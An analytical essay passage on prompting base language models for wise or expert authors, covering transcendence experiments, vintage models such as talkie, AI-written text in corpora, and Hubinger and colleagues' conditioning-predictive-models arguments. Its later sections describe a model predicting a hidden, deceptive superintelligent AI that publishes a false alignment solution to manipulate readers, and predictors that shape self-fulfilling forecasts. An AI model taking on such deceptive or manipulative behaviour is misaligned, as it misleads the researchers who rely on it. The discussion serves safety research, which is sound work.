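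Developers could instead tag every document in the corpus with its true web address and date. Hubinger and colleagues describe a version in which these tags appear at random points in the text. A user could then start a tag partway through a document and see which source the model predicts. This would help her check whether the model is continuing her prompt as fiction. Developers would have to keep false tags out of the training data, but users could still put them in prompts, as long as the model has learned to predict only the kind of text it was trained on.

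A tag can rule out most storytellers before the model reads any praise. Suppose that wise authors wrote 20% of the documents from a certain medical journal, ordinary authors 79.9% and storytellers 0.1%. If each kind of author is as likely as before to write the praising introduction, the probability that its author is wise is now 98%. The researchers did not test this proposal. Tags with future dates pose a further difficulty, because a model trained only on past text has no examples of them. The researchers suggest training the model on documents in chronological order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. True tags would help most with the first gap but little with the second, because good journals also publish confident papers with bad arguments.

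Another reply is that the model may predict a storyteller, but that this does not always make its advice worse. A novelist can spend months on a dilemma that a character faces for a minute, and the implied author of a good novel is often wiser than anyone in it. If the storytellers in the example gave good advice 80% of the time instead of 50%, the praising introduction would raise the share of good advice from 62% to 82%.

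Marks and colleagues recommend using fiction this way, by adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of good AI behavior in the corpus led to a better-behaved assistant after post-training, and more descriptions of bad behavior led to a worse-behaved one. They also note that some traits an AI system should have, such as being comfortable with people switching it off, are rare in existing fiction. Someone would have to deliberately write stories that show them.

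Good fiction narrows the first gap for values, because a thoughtful writer can imagine what a kind person would do. It narrows that gap much less for facts, since a novelist cannot work out the right dose of a drug through sympathy. It also leaves the second gap open, because a reader can mistake a sentimental novel for a wise one.

None of these replies closes the third gap. A prompt selects among the model's learned versions of authors. If its version of the right author is inaccurate, the remedy is a better predictor or more of that author's writing to learn from, and few wise people have published as much as Dennett.

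## The objection that the model cannot exceed its corpus

The objection is that a model trained to predict people's writing can do no better than those people did. It challenges premise 4, that the corpus supports output good enough for the task. More of Dennett's writing would help a model predict what he would say, but it would not help the model solve a problem he could not.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, found little discussion of whether human performance is a ceiling, although AI had caught up with people on many tests largely by learning to predict what they would do. An experiment from the same year seemed to support the objection. Researchers asked how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove, and most people chose the teapot. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence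 Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, five language models roughly matched people on an imitation task but did worse on this kind of innovation. Those models are long out of date. Newer systems don't settle the question either, because developers also train them on rewards and on text from other models, so if one outdoes people, the ability may not come from predicting human text.

### Four limits

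"No better than those people" can mean several things. Take an exam with 50 questions on law and 50 on medicine. A lawyer answers 90% of the law questions correctly and 20% of the medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse, so each scores 55 out of 100. Someone with neither training scores 20. If the three wrote equal shares of a corpus, there are four possible limits on a model trained on it:

- The average author scores about 43.
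- The best single author scores 55.
- The authors' combined knowledge is worth 90, because someone could give the law questions to the lawyer and the medical questions to the doctor.
- What the model can compute may be lower or higher than any of these. A small model might not learn everything the lawyer knows, and a powerful one might work out answers that nobody in the corpus knew.

A prompt for a wise or expert author has the model write as one person, so it seems that the model can do no better than the best single author in its corpus. Whether that limit holds depends on how people use the model and on what the model must do to predict text.

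### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write can take more ability than those people have. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list could pick two primes and multiply them. A model sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows, which is much harder and impractical for very large numbers. Scientists only have to report how an experiment turned out, but a model predicting their results section has to work out the result in advance.

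Notes posted online under the name Eli make a similar point about the board game Go. A program that imitated the master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar would be harder to build than one that could beat him, because the imitator would have to play exactly as he did, while a stronger program could play in many different ways.

Some commenters objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human. They argued that a task's difficulty depends on the standard of success, and that predicting text well enough to pass for a typical person is much easier than predicting it almost perfectly. Critics and defenders do agree on the narrower claim that training continues to reward better predictions after a model reaches human ability. This removes one reason to expect models to stop improving at that level, but it doesn't show that any particular model will surpass it.

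Yudkowsky also distinguishes making errors from predicting them. An actress who knows someone extremely well could reproduce that person's mistakes in a performance without being as prone to them herself. A predictor might likewise be more capable than the author it predicts, but that ability is hard to use because the model should still write the author's mistakes, as with the character who says water boils at 50°C. The text therefore shows the predicted author's ability. This holds whether or not the model is called a "simulator", janus's term for a model that writes by sampling from its own predictions. Yudkowsky rejects the term, though a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defends it.

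A user could try to draw out the hidden ability by prompting for a better author. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this won't work if nobody today could plausibly perform the task at the level requested. The model will then predict a failed attempt, even if it could have produced a successful one.

### Taking the likeliest answer

Changing how a program draws tokens can produce better answers than any single author gives. Programs have a setting for this called temperature. If the model gives an option the probability p, the program chooses it with a probability proportional to

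p^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program follows the model's probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always takes the likeliest option.

Suppose every author in a corpus gives the right answer to a certain kind of question 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a perfect predictor is right 40% of the time, like its authors. At 0.1 it is right about 90% of the time, and near 0 it is almost always right. Low temperature works like a vote among the authors, which the right answer wins because their errors are split between two wrong ones.

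Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters on records of human games from the website Lichess. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The networks saw the moves and the result of each game, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

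Zhang and colleagues say a model achieves transcendence when it outperforms the best of the experts who produced its data. Their chess networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when sampled at a temperature of 0.001. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player rated 1500 would score about 95% against one rated 1000. At higher temperatures, the networks lost their advantage over the players they were trained on.

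They also proved that a perfect predictor cannot do this at a temperature of 1 if every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. The model's output is then an average of the experts' outputs, so its expected score is

R(model) = [ R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k) ] / k

An average can't exceed its largest term. In this setting, the gain has to come from the way the program uses the predictions.

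The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The network chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The uneven gains fit the idea of a vote, because a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

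The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data weren't diverse enough. In common positions, the moves in its training games varied less than the moves in weaker players' games. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't compute much better moves than a player rated 1500, whatever games it learns from. The comparison of three networks doesn't rule this out.

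Reports are harder to improve this way than chess moves. Choosing the most likely token at each step is not the same as voting on whole reports, and the base model davinci mostly repeated itself at temperature zero. Even a true vote on each claim could produce contradictions, as it did with the three surgeons. Zhang and colleagues also state that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

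### Errors that people share

Now suppose that 55% of the answers in a corpus contain the same error, 40% are right and 5% contain some other error. A perfect predictor is right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only about 4% of the time at 0.1, and its accuracy approaches 0% as the temperature approaches 0. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model more accurate when people's errors are independent, but makes it repeat an error more often when most people share it.

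Some moral errors are particular to one person, and others are widely shared. One judge is too harsh because she is tired, another favors a friend, and a third dislikes a defendant's accent. These lapses are mostly unrelated, so they tend to cancel out in a vote among many judges. But if most judges in a society accept slavery, voting will confirm their error.

Talkie, a language model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026, illustrates the problem. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes it as trained only on English text from before 1931. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares it to an educated gentleman of the imperial era, very well read but full of bad ideas. The characters it produces are also unrepresentative of the period. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that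 they include physicians, journalists, gentlemen and a surprising number of Londoners. People of that class wrote much of the printed record, so their errors influence the model more than those of the people they ruled or employed.

Prompting may help here, because few moral errors have been universal. In the example with the shared error, a user could look for a prompt that is 1.5 times as likely to come from the authors who are right as from those who share the error. This would change the odds from 40:55 to 60:55. A program that takes the most likely answer would then be right every time, so even a weak clue about the author can be enough. But the user has to know how the people who were right tended to write. If she only asks for a wise author, the model may predict someone whom people of the period considered wise.

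A prompt can also make voting less useful. If it names one surgeon, other surgeons' judgments no longer cancel out her errors. Taking the most likely answer removes her occasional slips but repeats her habitual mistakes every time. A prompt for experienced surgeons in general keeps the benefits of voting but also includes weaker surgeons.

### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends earlier work on transcendence by Zhang and several of the same researchers. The researchers built an encyclopedia of fictional people and places, with simulated experts who each wrote about part of it. Because the facts were invented, the language models they used could not already know them.

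They first confirmed the effect of voting. One hundred experts each knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

Abreu and colleagues then gave the experts different specialties. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model could answer almost all questions correctly, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. In the example of the lawyer and the doctor, if lawyers write 95% of the text about law, a predictor answers a legal question correctly 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5% of the time. If doctors write the same share of the text about medicine, the model scores 86.5% on the whole exam, compared with 55% for either author. It doesn't need a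 low temperature, because the subject of the question already points to the right author. This may be another reason expert personas add so little accuracy.

For two experts a and b, the researchers proved that transcendence of this kind requires

E[ (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) ] > 0

Here r is how well an expert does on a question, g is the probability that this expert wrote the text about it, and E is the average over questions. The condition requires people to write more about the questions they answer better than other people do. It may fail for moral advice, since people with poor judgment can be very willing to give it.

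A harder test asked for facts that no expert knew. For example, one expert might know the town where a person was born, and another might know which country that town is in, while the question asks for the person's country of birth. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of combined facts that single experts did know. It answered 34% of the new questions correctly. A shortcut that ignored the connection between the facts would have scored 20%. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised accuracy to 37%.

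The model answered questions about single facts almost perfectly, so it had the facts it needed but usually failed to combine them. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose above 60%. Each step then required something that one of the experts knew.

These results show that a model can exceed the best single author in its corpus, but that limits on what it can compute can leave it well short of its authors' combined knowledge. Joining two facts is still far from solving a problem that nobody has solved. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, which the most ambitious uses of the strategy might need.

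### A panel of economists

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) tested expert personas on questions without an answer key. They used 885 policy propositions from 2011 to 2026, put to a panel of leading academic economists who vote by choosing among five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They told each of 15 post-trained models that it was an expert academic economist and had it choose an answer at a temperature of zero.

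The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose the panel's most common answer 64.6% of the time. Individual economists chose it 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models beat that rate. This looks like the chess result, because most models matched the group's verdict more often than a typical member did. But the panel's votes are public, so part of the result may come from models having memorized them. Among older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose sharply on propositions published just after its training data ended, but Claude 3 Haiku's did not.

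The models did worse when the economists disagreed. For each additional point in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, the models' average distance from the most common answer grew by 0.43 points. The models also did worse on more recent propositions, but controlling for disagreement and uncertainty among the economists shrank this effect by about 74% and left it statistically insignificant. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models depend on a clear consensus in their training text and that their apparent expertise is often an illusion.

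That goes further than the evidence. If 90% of economists choose the same answer, an economist picked at random matches it 90% of the time, but if they split 40/30/30, the rate falls to 40%. Disagreement makes the most common answer harder for people to match too, and the regression doesn't compare the models with individual economists facing the same level of disagreement. Gürdal and Torul also acknowledge that their score treats the dominant view as correct. A model would lose points for being right when most economists were wrong, so the study can show how well models reproduce a consensus but not whether they can improve on one.

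Its findings about confidence are more worrying for users. The models rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10 on average, while the economists rated theirs at 5.8. Several models remained confident on the most contested topics, although they rarely matched the panel there. Thirteen models also agreed more readily with market-oriented economists than with those who favor government intervention. On a question that divides the profession, a slight lean like this can determine a model's most likely answer, and the user will see a firm answer even though the panel was split.

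### Text from the future

If people today can't write what a user needs, the user might ask for what people will write later. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompting a model for posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, from the year 2050. If the model really predicted the future, it would have to infer how research will develop and show what researchers are likely to have found by then.

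A prompt can have a future date, but every text in the corpus with such a date was written before it, as a novel, a forecast or a joke, or by someone who mistyped the year. A model that continues the prompt as these writers would will produce a present-day author's idea of 2050. To produce anything else, it has to treat its corpus as a collection that will keep growing and could one day include a document from 2050. Hubinger and colleagues think this is possible, since a corpus already contains documents from many different years. But their best guess in 2023 was that models instead predicted text from an alternative present. When they told GPT-3.5 to write from a later date, it still tended to use "today" for the actual present.

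Talkie's forecasts can be checked against events that have already happened. When someone asks it about 2026, it describes a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, according to The Decoder. It also calls a second world war unlikely. We can't tell from these answers alone whether a writer in 1930 would have imagined the future this way or whether the poor forecast is the model's own.

Talkie's makers also measured how surprising the model finds short descriptions of historical events. Surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Some of the increase may come from new vocabulary, but a model that found those decades so surprising probably could not have predicted what people would write in them. Training on documents in chronological order, which Hubinger and colleagues suggest, could teach a model that it should predict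 the future without giving it the knowledge to do so.

They also consider removing from the corpus whatever makes the desired text implausible. A model trained without evidence that alignment is unsolved may assign a higher probability to text that presents a solution. But it may instead learn to predict the effects of the filtering, and removing the evidence doesn't supply the solution.

### Years of research on request

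A user can also ask for a document that would take more work to produce, instead of one from a later date. Hubinger and colleagues do this when they ask for the report a researcher would write after a year of work. To predict that report well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have learned, including the results of experiments that nobody has run. If it can't, it will write a report that only looks like the product of a year's work.

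Writing out the intermediate work gives the model more computation, much as it did for the model that wrote down the intermediate fact. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the reasoning is only as trustworthy as the reasoner the model predicts at each step. Small errors also add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and every step has to be right, an argument of 100 steps is correct only about 37% of the time. Human researchers have the same problem and deal with it by running experiments and having colleagues check their work. A model writing alone has to predict the results of those checks too.

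One way to extend the work is to feed each simulated year of research into the prompt for the next, but the finished research then looks as if it appeared overnight, and each further year makes the situation stranger. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to divide a problem into parts and run separate predictions on each, so that every prompt describes something fairly likely. This suits problems that people can divide, but it is less useful when each discovery depends on the one before, as it often does in research.

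### Asking for a higher score

Return-conditioned learning is a more formal way to ask for better work. Developers label each training record with the score it achieved, called its return, and train a model to predict the record from the label. A user then prompts the model with a high score. In chess, the label could be the player's rating. Zhang and colleagues didn't give their networks ratings, so nobody could prompt the networks to play like someone rated 1800.

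The method is another way to select a good author within the range of the data, but the training data don't determine what the model should do above that range. Suppose reviewers grade a million reports from 1 to 10, and no report deserves more than an 8. A clerk mistypes one grade in 10,000 as a 10. The corpus then contains about 100 reports labeled 10, all of ordinary quality. A perfect predictor of this corpus would answer a request for a 10 with an ordinary report.

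If there are no mistaken labels, the model might instead extend a trend. It may have learned that reports with higher scores contain fewer errors and clearer arguments, and continue that trend past a score of 8. This could work for faults the model can already recognize and leave out. It is less likely to produce a new idea, because the difference between reports scored 6 and 8 may give no hint of what a 10 would contain.

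High scores can also reflect luck. Suppose none of 1,000 careful investors doubled their money last year, while 50 of 1,000 gamblers did and the other 950 lost everything. If a user asks for the decisions of someone who doubled their money, a perfect predictor will write as one of the 50 gamblers. A user who followed the gamblers' method would lose everything 95% of the time. Scoring the quality of a decision rather than its outcome would avoid this problem, but only if someone can judge that quality.

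This is especially hard for moral judgment. If reviewers in 1930 had graded moral essays, they would have given the top grades to the essays they admired. A model asked for an essay that would earn a higher grade than any in its data might write one that is even more admirable by the standards of 1930.

### Recognizing better judgment

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a practical way to find a model's limit. A user could write prompts that ask for increasingly impressive work, measure the quality of the output, and stop when it no longer improves. Asking for more after that would bring no benefit and would raise the chance that the model predicts an AI author. The method works only if the user can measure quality. She can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, and she can test a chess network by having it play games, but moral judgment has no comparable test. Hubinger and colleagues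 doubt that people can reliably tell whether far-future states of the world are good, because those states are likely to be complex and unfamiliar.

Even a fairly good reader would struggle to recognize better judgment if it were rare. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wiser than anything in the corpus. The reader accepts 60% of these, and 20% of the rest because they are eloquent. Only about 14% of the answers she accepts (0.03/0.22) are the wiser ones.

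She can improve these odds by looking at reasons instead of conclusions. A wiser answer might point out a group of people everyone had overlooked, or show that a practice conflicts with a principle its defenders already accept. She could check both claims without first agreeing with the conclusion. An answer that rested on a new basic value would be much harder to check, as it was for Smith's two philosophers.

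A model trained only on old text, such as talkie, would allow a more direct test. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers a modern counterpart with the same architecture and training compute. Researchers could prompt both base models for wise advice on questions about which moral opinion has changed since 1930, and see whether the prompt moves the older model's answers toward the newer model's. They would have to check whether any improvement came from dissenters already in the old corpus, and they would be assuming that present-day opinion is the better guide. With the same caveats, they could also show the older model's most unusual answers to readers who don't know their source, and count how many of the good ones the readers dismiss.

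## The objection that the model predicts AI-written text

Asking for better work than people usually produce can make an AI the most likely author, but premise 5 requires the predicted author to be human. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this premise will get harder to satisfy because AI systems are writing a growing share of the text in corpora. As these systems improve, high quality also becomes stronger evidence that an AI wrote a text.

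### Why better text points to an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a chess program. The same prompt for such a game would therefore have selected a human author in 1990 and an AI in 2022.

Suppose AI systems wrote 5% of a corpus and people wrote the other 95%. Suppose also that AI systems write an outstanding answer to a certain kind of question 1% of the time, and people 0.01% of the time. Outstanding answers by AI systems then make up 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of the corpus, and those by people 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.0095%. An outstanding answer is therefore about 84% likely to come from an AI system, even though people wrote most of the text.

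The result depends mostly on the hundredfold difference in how often AI systems and people write outstanding answers. When AI systems write 5% of the corpus, an AI is the more likely author only if it is more than 19 times as likely as a person to write the answer. This is easily true for chess, but may not be for a letter consoling a grieving friend. If people wrote outstanding letters ten times as often as AI systems, asking for one would lower the probability of an AI author from 5% to about 0.5%. The objection therefore applies most strongly in fields where AI systems already outdo people, which may also be where users are most tempted to ask for superhuman work.

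### AI text in recent corpora

The 5% in this example is now low for much of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in modern corpora. They ran one AI detector on every page and a second on the English pages, then corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022, and their growth rates imply that it was about 11% in January 2025.

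Narrower studies give different figures. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. They also cite an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. The AI share of all pages could still be rising, since new pages can keep adding AI text to a web that people mostly wrote.

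AI text is also unevenly distributed. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and on 32.8% of English pages but 17.0% of those in other languages. A prompt that points to a university website would therefore lower the initial probability of an AI author. But with the same hundredfold difference as before, an outstanding answer on a .edu page would still be about 87% likely to be AI-written.

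The share of web pages containing AI text is only a rough guide to its share of a training corpus. A page counts as AI text in this study even if an AI only edited it, and developers combine pages from many years and discard many of them. They also add AI text deliberately. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, including "trillions" of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code written by earlier Qwen models. Even two trillion would be nearly 6% of the total. The base models in the test of "moral" and "immoral" persons were therefore trained on a substantial amount of AI text.

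For other models the share may be much higher. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company that prepared the data for the Trinity models generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. If all of them went into the 20-trillion-token mix for the largest model, they made up about 40% of it. About 6.5 trillion of the tokens came from rephrasing web text, so an AI chose the words, but the ideas may have come from a person. It isn't clear whom a model should treat as the author of such text.

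Some developers also keep only the AI text that scores best. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) used Qwen2.5 models to answer mathematical questions and another model to grade the answers, and kept only those that scored at least 9 out of 10. This filtering raises the proportion of AI answers in the corpus that are good, which strengthens the association between quality and an AI author.

Developers sometimes use a finished assistant to write training text for the next base model. In 2024, the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* described how the post-trained model Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct wrote mathematical text for the pre-training of its successors. A base model trained this way learns to predict a post-trained model's writing, even though it has not been post-trained itself.

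The clearest sign that a base model is predicting AI-written text would be that it introduces itself as an existing chatbot, since nobody has trained it to play that character. Little in older corpora would lead a model to do this. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases that assistants use about themselves. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an older public corpus, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in another, Dolma. In a collection of post-training data, it occurs 2,664 times per billion. The older corpora mostly contain people's descriptions of machines that speak, so a base model trained on them and prompted with "AI:" would draw mainly on human ideas of an AI. Newer corpora may contain much more text written by assistants. Researchers could test the effect by asking base models trained on older and newer corpora who they are, and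 counting how often they name a real chatbot.

### An article by "an AI writer"

Hubinger and colleagues found a possible case with text-davinci-002, a post-trained GPT-3.5 model. They gave it the heading "The future of AI" and took the most probable token at every step. The model wrote a bland article about lost jobs and possible misuse that called the future "both exciting and uncertain". It then completed the sentence "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". They infer that by the end of the article, the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author.

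When they asked for the author directly after the heading, the model answered "Sophia". They suggest that the model may have recognized its own prose as typical of an AI, or that articles may be more likely to end with a statement of authorship when the author is an AI. The name complicates the comparison, because Sophia is also a well-known humanoid robot. They also warn that post-training may have made the model more likely to say that it is an AI. They reproduced the sample on the same day, but the model gave different output when they tried again later.

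If the model did respond to its own prose, the same could happen in any long text. Suppose the probability of an AI author is 5% at the start, and an AI is 1.5 times as likely as a person to write each paragraph the model produces. The probability rises to about 29% after five paragraphs and 75% after ten. The text could therefore start in the voice of a real engineer and drift into an imitation of an AI.

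A perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 would not drift like this on average, because its text would contain no more signs of an AI author than its starting estimate implied. A model drifts only if it is better at recognizing AI text than at avoiding writing it. Laubrock's experiments suggest this is possible, since the models' internal states separated human from AI text well. But the models' answers about authorship were often wrong, so asking a model to complete "This article was written by" is a poor way to check for drift. A classifier applied to the model's internal states while it writes might work better.

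### Bland prose and self-prediction

If the model predicts an AI author, the consequences range from dull writing to serious danger. In the mildest case, the model writes like an ordinary assistant. The homeowner with the cracked wall would get a tidy list of possible causes and a recommendation to consult a professional. She wanted an engineer's judgment, which the most likely AI author doesn't have. The problem could grow over successive models. Visokay and colleagues expect that, in the extreme, future models could write less like people and more like earlier versions of themselves.

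A stranger failure occurs when a model predicts its own output. In a long text, most of the model's input is its own recent output. If it infers that it is the author, any continuation becomes a correct prediction, because the text it is predicting is whatever it writes next. The corpus then no longer constrains the text, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee much about the result.

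They expect this kind of recognition because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model that can't factor an enormous number will write wrong factors, but it may be able to multiply them and detect the error. The error would be evidence that the text isn't genuine and that a similar model may have written it.

The remedy would be to train a model to continue every text as if it had appeared on the internet, regardless of who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how reliably training can do this, but they expect developers to work on it for commercial reasons, since a model that merely predicts itself is of little use. Developers have less commercial reason to prevent a model from predicting other AI systems, which might be very capable and hostile.

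### A hostile AI with no example in the corpus

Suppose a user asks the model for a full solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now. People are very unlikely to find one that soon. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model will therefore give a higher probability to the author being a deceptive AI, far more capable than people, that publishes a false solution to manipulate its readers. The model would then write its best guess at what such an AI would publish.

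This can happen even if the corpus contains no text by a hostile AI. A good predictor estimates what could have produced a text, including causes it has no examples of, much as astronomers can infer an unseen planet from its pull on others. The predictor needs only enough understanding to represent the possibility that such an AI exists and might deceive people. An unlikely achievement then makes that possibility more probable. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that models will predict a hostile superintelligent AI before anyone has built one.

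Claiming a solution in the prompt is not enough, however, because people often make false claims. The prompt in the following example also describes endorsements and detailed technical checks. A wrong paper almost never has these, but a real solution or a sufficiently clever fake certainly would.

| Explanation | Probability before the checks | Probability of the checks | Share after the checks |
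|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote a wrong or joking paper | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| People found a real solution | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 9% |
| A hidden, hostile AI wrote it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 91% |

Before the checks, the paper is almost certainly a human mistake or joke, and the probability that a hostile AI wrote it is only about 0.1%. The checks rule out the mistakes but leave a hostile AI ten times as likely as a human success. Observations that help a user exclude parodists can therefore make a hostile AI more likely when the work is beyond what people could plausibly do.

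The example assumes that the model reasons about hidden causes. A model that only continues the kinds of documents it has seen would write a typical overconfident paper. The example also assumes that the model considers a hidden superintelligence more likely than a human success. The numbers in the table are invented, and if the two middle probabilities were reversed, people would be ten times as likely as the AI. Finally, the table assumes that a hostile AI would choose to produce this particular text. Hubinger and colleagues argue that an AI that knew which observations users would ask for could arrange them, but they acknowledge that the danger is smaller if this is less certain.

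The text must also be harmful. A weak model might write what a novelist would write for a villainous machine, and a careful reader might notice. Hubinger and colleagues reply that it would be unwise to trust even a human researcher who was trying to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do. This seems right about the researcher's intentions, but he could still deceive only as well as a human can. The danger therefore grows with the model's ability, and an experiment with GPT-3.5 could not show how serious it will become.

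They also point out that a model can safely predict the future only when hostile AI is unlikely to exist in it. Without a way to distinguish such futures from dangerous ones, the strategy would work only in a world that was already likely to be safe.

### Predictions about a world that contains predictors

A predictor can also cause trouble by taking its own influence into account. If people act on its forecasts, some will be self-fulfilling. Pre-training neither rewards nor discourages using this influence. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might settle on forecasts that make the world easier to predict, and they note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Users would reject forecasts that looked terrible, but this would favor outcomes that only look good. To avoid the problem, the prompt would have to describe a world without any powerful AI, hostile or not, because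 even well-behaved predictors could react to one another's forecasts.

A model might also assign some probability to its data coming from a simulation, whose operator could change what comes next. Better prompts don't help, since a simulation could contain the same observations. The more unlikely a prompt is, the more the model may favor this explanation. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that predicts only what the actual, physical process of collecting data would record. They think confirming that a model works this way will probably require tools for examining its internals.

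### Prompts about a different world

A user could try to exclude AI authors by describing a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories or AI funding has collapsed for a long time. Hubinger and colleagues consider a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work for many years.

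Such a prompt can only report observations, and a hidden superintelligence could fake them. The more unlikely the events it describes, the less unlikely the discovery can be before the AI becomes the more likely author. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a superintelligence that already exists and can fake anything. If a war that spares the researchers has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and their discovery has a probability of 1 in 100 after such a war, the combined probability is also 1 in 100,000. Human researchers and the hidden AI are then equally likely authors, and any greater discovery would make the AI more likely. These probabilities are the model's, which may differ from the user's. A model that considers nuclear war nearly impossible could treat the report of one as evidence of manipulation.

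The user could instead accept that an AI may write the answer, and describe a world in which AI systems are more likely to be well aligned. The prompt might say that all the leading developers have adopted a particular safe method, and that they cooperate more and test more thoroughly than in reality. But the user has to know which method is safe, and if she does, developers could use it directly. If the model has learned that the method she describes does not work, the prompt may raise the probability of mistakes or deception.

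Hubinger and colleagues see more promise in using such a description as a backup. A prompt could describe a world where AI systems are unlikely to exist and add that any that do exist were built by the safest known method. If the model still predicted an AI author instead of a human one, that AI might at least be a better one.

### Training on older text

Developers can reduce the probability of an AI author more directly by training only on text from before AI systems wrote much. The model's probability for a hidden superintelligence is then what a good predictor would have assigned at the cutoff date. This was a proposal in 2023, but several groups have since built models with historical cutoffs, often called vintage language models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946,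 and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

Models trained on old text are weaker, partly because little of it is available. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, about 1/670 as much text as Qwen3 was trained on. They compared the base model with others on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

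| Base model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Part of the difference comes from the tests, which can include questions about things nobody knew in 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford compared talkie with its modern counterpart and found that removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Bad scans explain some of the rest. In their experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books gave only 30% of the performance achieved by training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

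Better transcription and more text should therefore improve these models. Talkie's makers estimated in April 2026 that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But text from before 1931 contains no research on AI alignment, nor even a description of an electronic computer. After seeing example Python programs, talkie could write some correct ones, but these were all single lines or small changes to the examples. A user who wanted alignment research from such a model would first have to teach it much of what people have learned since 1930.

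Keeping later text out is also difficult. Talkie's training text was supposed to end with 1930, but the model has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. Such facts can enter a corpus through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. AI can also add text when it transcribes scans. Levine and colleagues found that newer AI transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes, but still consider it difficult to exclude all later text.

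Post-training can also bring back AI influence. Talkie's makers used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to grade the conversational version's answers, and an earlier version trained this way answered in lists like those in popular web articles. The strategy can avoid this problem by using the base model.

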